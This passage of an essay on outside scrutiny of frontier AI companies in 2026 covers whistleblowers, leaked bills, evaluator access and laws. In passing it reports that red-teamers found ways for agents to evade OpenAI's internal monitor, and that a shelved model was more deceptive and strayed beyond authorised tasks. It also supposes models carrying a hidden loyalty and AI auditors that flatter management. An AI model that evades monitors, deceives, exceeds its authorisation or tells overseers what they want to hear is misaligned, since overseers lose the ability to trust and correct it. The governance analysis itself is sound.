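Still, the three lost their jobs but not their freedom, and they could publish their side within days. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that twenty House Democrats asked OpenAI to protect whistleblowers and to keep its model pause in place until independent oversight exists. Former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic also testified to Byrne's committee on 13 October about leaving over safety concerns. *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, 2026) reports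 that MPs immediately put this evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind. People who leave can therefore still be heard, but their inside knowledge goes out of date, and it does so faster when research is accelerating.

### Objections that changed a plan

Outside criticism continued to reach OpenAI after the dismissals. On 22 October METR reported that one of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had spent three weeks trying to defeat the system that monitors OpenAI's internal AI agents. They had deep access and found several ways for an agent to avoid detection. They also found that when the testing began, OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns by trial and error. OpenAI said that month that it now monitors every such run for models at least as capable as its GPT-6 Astra.

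Anthropic partly gave way to criticism of a confidential AI safety bill it had been circulating in Congress. *Politico* published the bill on 16 October, and safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill already in Congress, according to an October 2026 report in The Next Web. Evaluators would not have needed a licence, and the government could have blocked a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The draft would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic called the wording on state laws "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it, but its promise did not cover the other provisions. The critics could make their case only because the text had leaked.

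OpenAI made a more expensive change in September, when it shelved the October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report relayed by Reuters. The *Journal* reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

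The shelving of the model is good evidence that safety staff could still stop a product, but weaker evidence that OpenAI listens to outsiders, because the objection came from its own tests. News of the shelved model and of the dismissals came three days apart. OpenAI evidently tolerated an expensive objection made through its own procedures, but the two sides dispute whether it also tolerates employees who take a concern to an outside evaluator.

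### A thousand signatures

On 18 November the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". It accused the company of warning against AI that improves itself while racing to build it first. According to The Next Web, the organisers also cited Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop commitments to pause unilaterally. The signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster, and included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. The Center counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

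Most of the signatories presumably knew far less about Anthropic than METR did, but they could make this complaint without confidential data, by comparing the company's public warnings with its public conduct.

It is unclear whether the statement changed anything. In early December Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay proposing principles for AI safety laws, including a speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves. The proposal addresses the same danger as the statement, but White points out that Amodei had already called on companies to "pace the frontier" in September, so the statement may not have influenced it. The proposal also differs from what the critics want, because a legal speed limit would bind every developer, while they object to what Anthropic is doing before any such limit exists.

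Anthropic can reasonably argue that if it stopped alone, less careful companies would take the lead. But every developer can make this argument, and it gives none of them a reason to slow down first. It also makes this criticism much harder to act on than a complaint about the wording of a bill. The evidence that led Brazilian mayors to adopt reminder letters was also easy to act on.

### When fewer people do the work

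The three researchers at OpenAI could raise concerns with METR because of what they had learned through their work. Automation could remove people like them even if no company fired anyone to silence them. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says the company is delegating a growing share of AI development to AI systems, and reports that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025.

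A company whose AI can do a researcher's work has ordinary business reasons to employ fewer researchers. People are expensive and slow down a process that could otherwise run day and night, and a rival that replaces them may pull ahead. Even if the company keeps its staff, it may gradually move them away from important decisions. They would then know less about what the company was doing, and their threats to resign would have less effect. Journalists and officials who learn about the company from its employees would lose their sources. If AI also wrote the incident reports and handled the press, even the board might hear only what the system's operators wanted it to hear.

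Suppose an executive wanted to give a model a hidden loyalty, so that it favoured the executive's interests when advising governments. At present, dozens or hundreds of people might see some of the work on a major release, and several might check even a small change. Any of them could tell someone or refuse to take part. An executive who needed only AI systems to make the change would face no such risk, unless the systems themselves refused or reported it.

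Some invented numbers illustrate the difference. If *n* employees understand a dangerous decision and each has an independent chance *p* of telling somebody outside, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If each employee has a 2% chance of speaking out, the chance that at least one does is about 98% in a group of 200 but only 18% in a group of 10. If a few dismissals frighten everybody and each employee's chance falls to 0.5%, those figures drop to 63% and 5%. Someone on a large staff will therefore probably speak out even when employees are afraid, which is unlikely on a small staff. These figures assume that employees decide independently, but in reality one resignation may embolden others and one dismissal may frighten them all.

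Staff do not always use their leverage to correct their leaders. In November 2023, after OpenAI's board removed the chief executive, Sam Altman, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave unless he returned, and he was back within days. The employees' leverage protected him from the board that was meant to oversee him, whether or not the board was right to remove him.

Automation has not yet made AI researchers dispensable. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said on average that its best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, but one researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest reason for the company's acceleration, according to Brinsa. As long as AI makes researchers more productive without replacing them, a company may want more of them. Soviet physicists could object because the state could not replace them. AI researchers have some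 of the same protection, though the systems they are building may end it.

A company could also use AI for oversight. Thousands of AI auditors could read every line of code and every internal message, which no human staff could do. Their value would depend on who received their reports and who could change their instructions, and an auditor that flatters management would be worse than none. Executives may also think that running a company with few people is dangerous for them. An outsider can threaten or bribe three executives much more easily than a workforce of thousands, and a government that wanted to seize the company would not need a large staff to cooperate.

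### Rivals, investors, courts and customers

A company still faces outside pressure after it automates. Customers can switch to a competitor, and dissatisfied researchers can go to work for one, at least while companies still want researchers. Competition also keeps any one group of executives from making all the important decisions. But Anthropic cites competition as its reason for hiding METR's evidence, and Byrne argued that this reason reinforces concerns that companies are putting rivalry ahead of public safety. So competition can also make each company more secretive.

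Investors can obtain information that the public cannot, because a company selling shares must by law disclose serious risks. Anthropic used such a disclosure to announce that it had met its acceleration threshold. However, investors mainly care about harm that will cost the company money. They are more likely to object to a model that exposes the company to lawsuits than to one that quietly increases the company's political influence.

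Courts can force a company to produce documents whether or not the company approves of the person asking, and they could test OpenAI's account of the dismissals against the evidence. But they usually act after the harm, and only if somebody knows enough to sue.

Customers may be the last to learn that a company has become much more powerful, because they see only the models it releases. Mowshowitz reports that when METR added Anthropic's recent internal models to the public ones, the estimated acceleration rose from about 1.7 to 1.9. He thinks someone looking only at the released models could have argued that there had been a single jump and no lasting change of pace.

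Outside experts can also become less independent. Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the British prime minister, took a lobbying role at Anthropic while intending to remain chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds research, much of it on AI. In a letter to the AI minister, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), the MP Chi Onwurah called this a clear conflict of interest and asked what safeguards were in place. This doesn't show that Clifford's judgement has changed. But if many of the best-informed critics hope to work for the companies, the companies will hear less independent criticism.

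### Which protections are law

Much of the present system is voluntary. Anthropic and other companies have pledged in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Anthropic granted METR access freely and could end it just as freely. In Britain, Byrne's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee was still asking in September whether safety tests before release and reports of serious incidents should be compulsory (*Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee*, 2026).

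Whistleblower protection helps information get out and lets employees argue with their managers. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, forbids frontier developers from punishing certain safety staff for reporting a serious danger to public safety or a breach of the act. It protects reports to the state's attorney general, federal authorities, and managers or colleagues with the power to investigate. Private evaluators such as METR are not on that list, so the act could protect a researcher who writes to the attorney general but not one who tells METR the same thing. Adding accredited evaluators to the list would close that gap, provided the law also required them to guard what they learned.

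Disclosure rules give outsiders information they can use to criticise AI companies. The California act makes large developers publish their safety plans and a summary of their risk assessments, and report critical incidents to the state. Developers may redact trade secrets, but must describe and justify the redactions as far as they can and keep the full text for five years. New York's governor signed a similar disclosure law in December 2025. These laws would do little to stop a company from choosing the more reassuring of two defensible summaries, as Anthropic arguably did in August. To catch that, someone has to compare the public version with the private one.

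Independent evaluators can do that, and they also bring criticism directly to the people who decide. California requires large developers to report how much they used outside evaluators, but does not require them to use any. Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has let the European Commission demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, and appoint independent experts to do the evaluation. An evaluator with that authority does not need to stay on good terms with the company. But staff may tell a regulator less, so voluntary access like METR's would still be useful.

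Neither California's act nor the EU's gives legislatures and courts access to the best AI models for their own work. Such access would help them prepare their own criticism, for instance by letting them check a company's risk report as quickly as the company wrote it. They would need a model that the company could not secretly alter for them, ideally a rival company's model as well, and enough technical staff to use them well. A Commons committee would still have little practical means of punishing an American company for withholding evidence. Congress can enforce a subpoena, but its main AI safety bill had not yet passed in October 2026.

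All these measures can put a good argument in front of a company's leaders, but none makes the leaders accept it, so the power to block a model may matter more than any of them. Anthropic's leaked draft would have let the government use that power only after showing a court that a catastrophe was imminent. A court could rarely be sure of this until very late, particularly if the company held most of the evidence.
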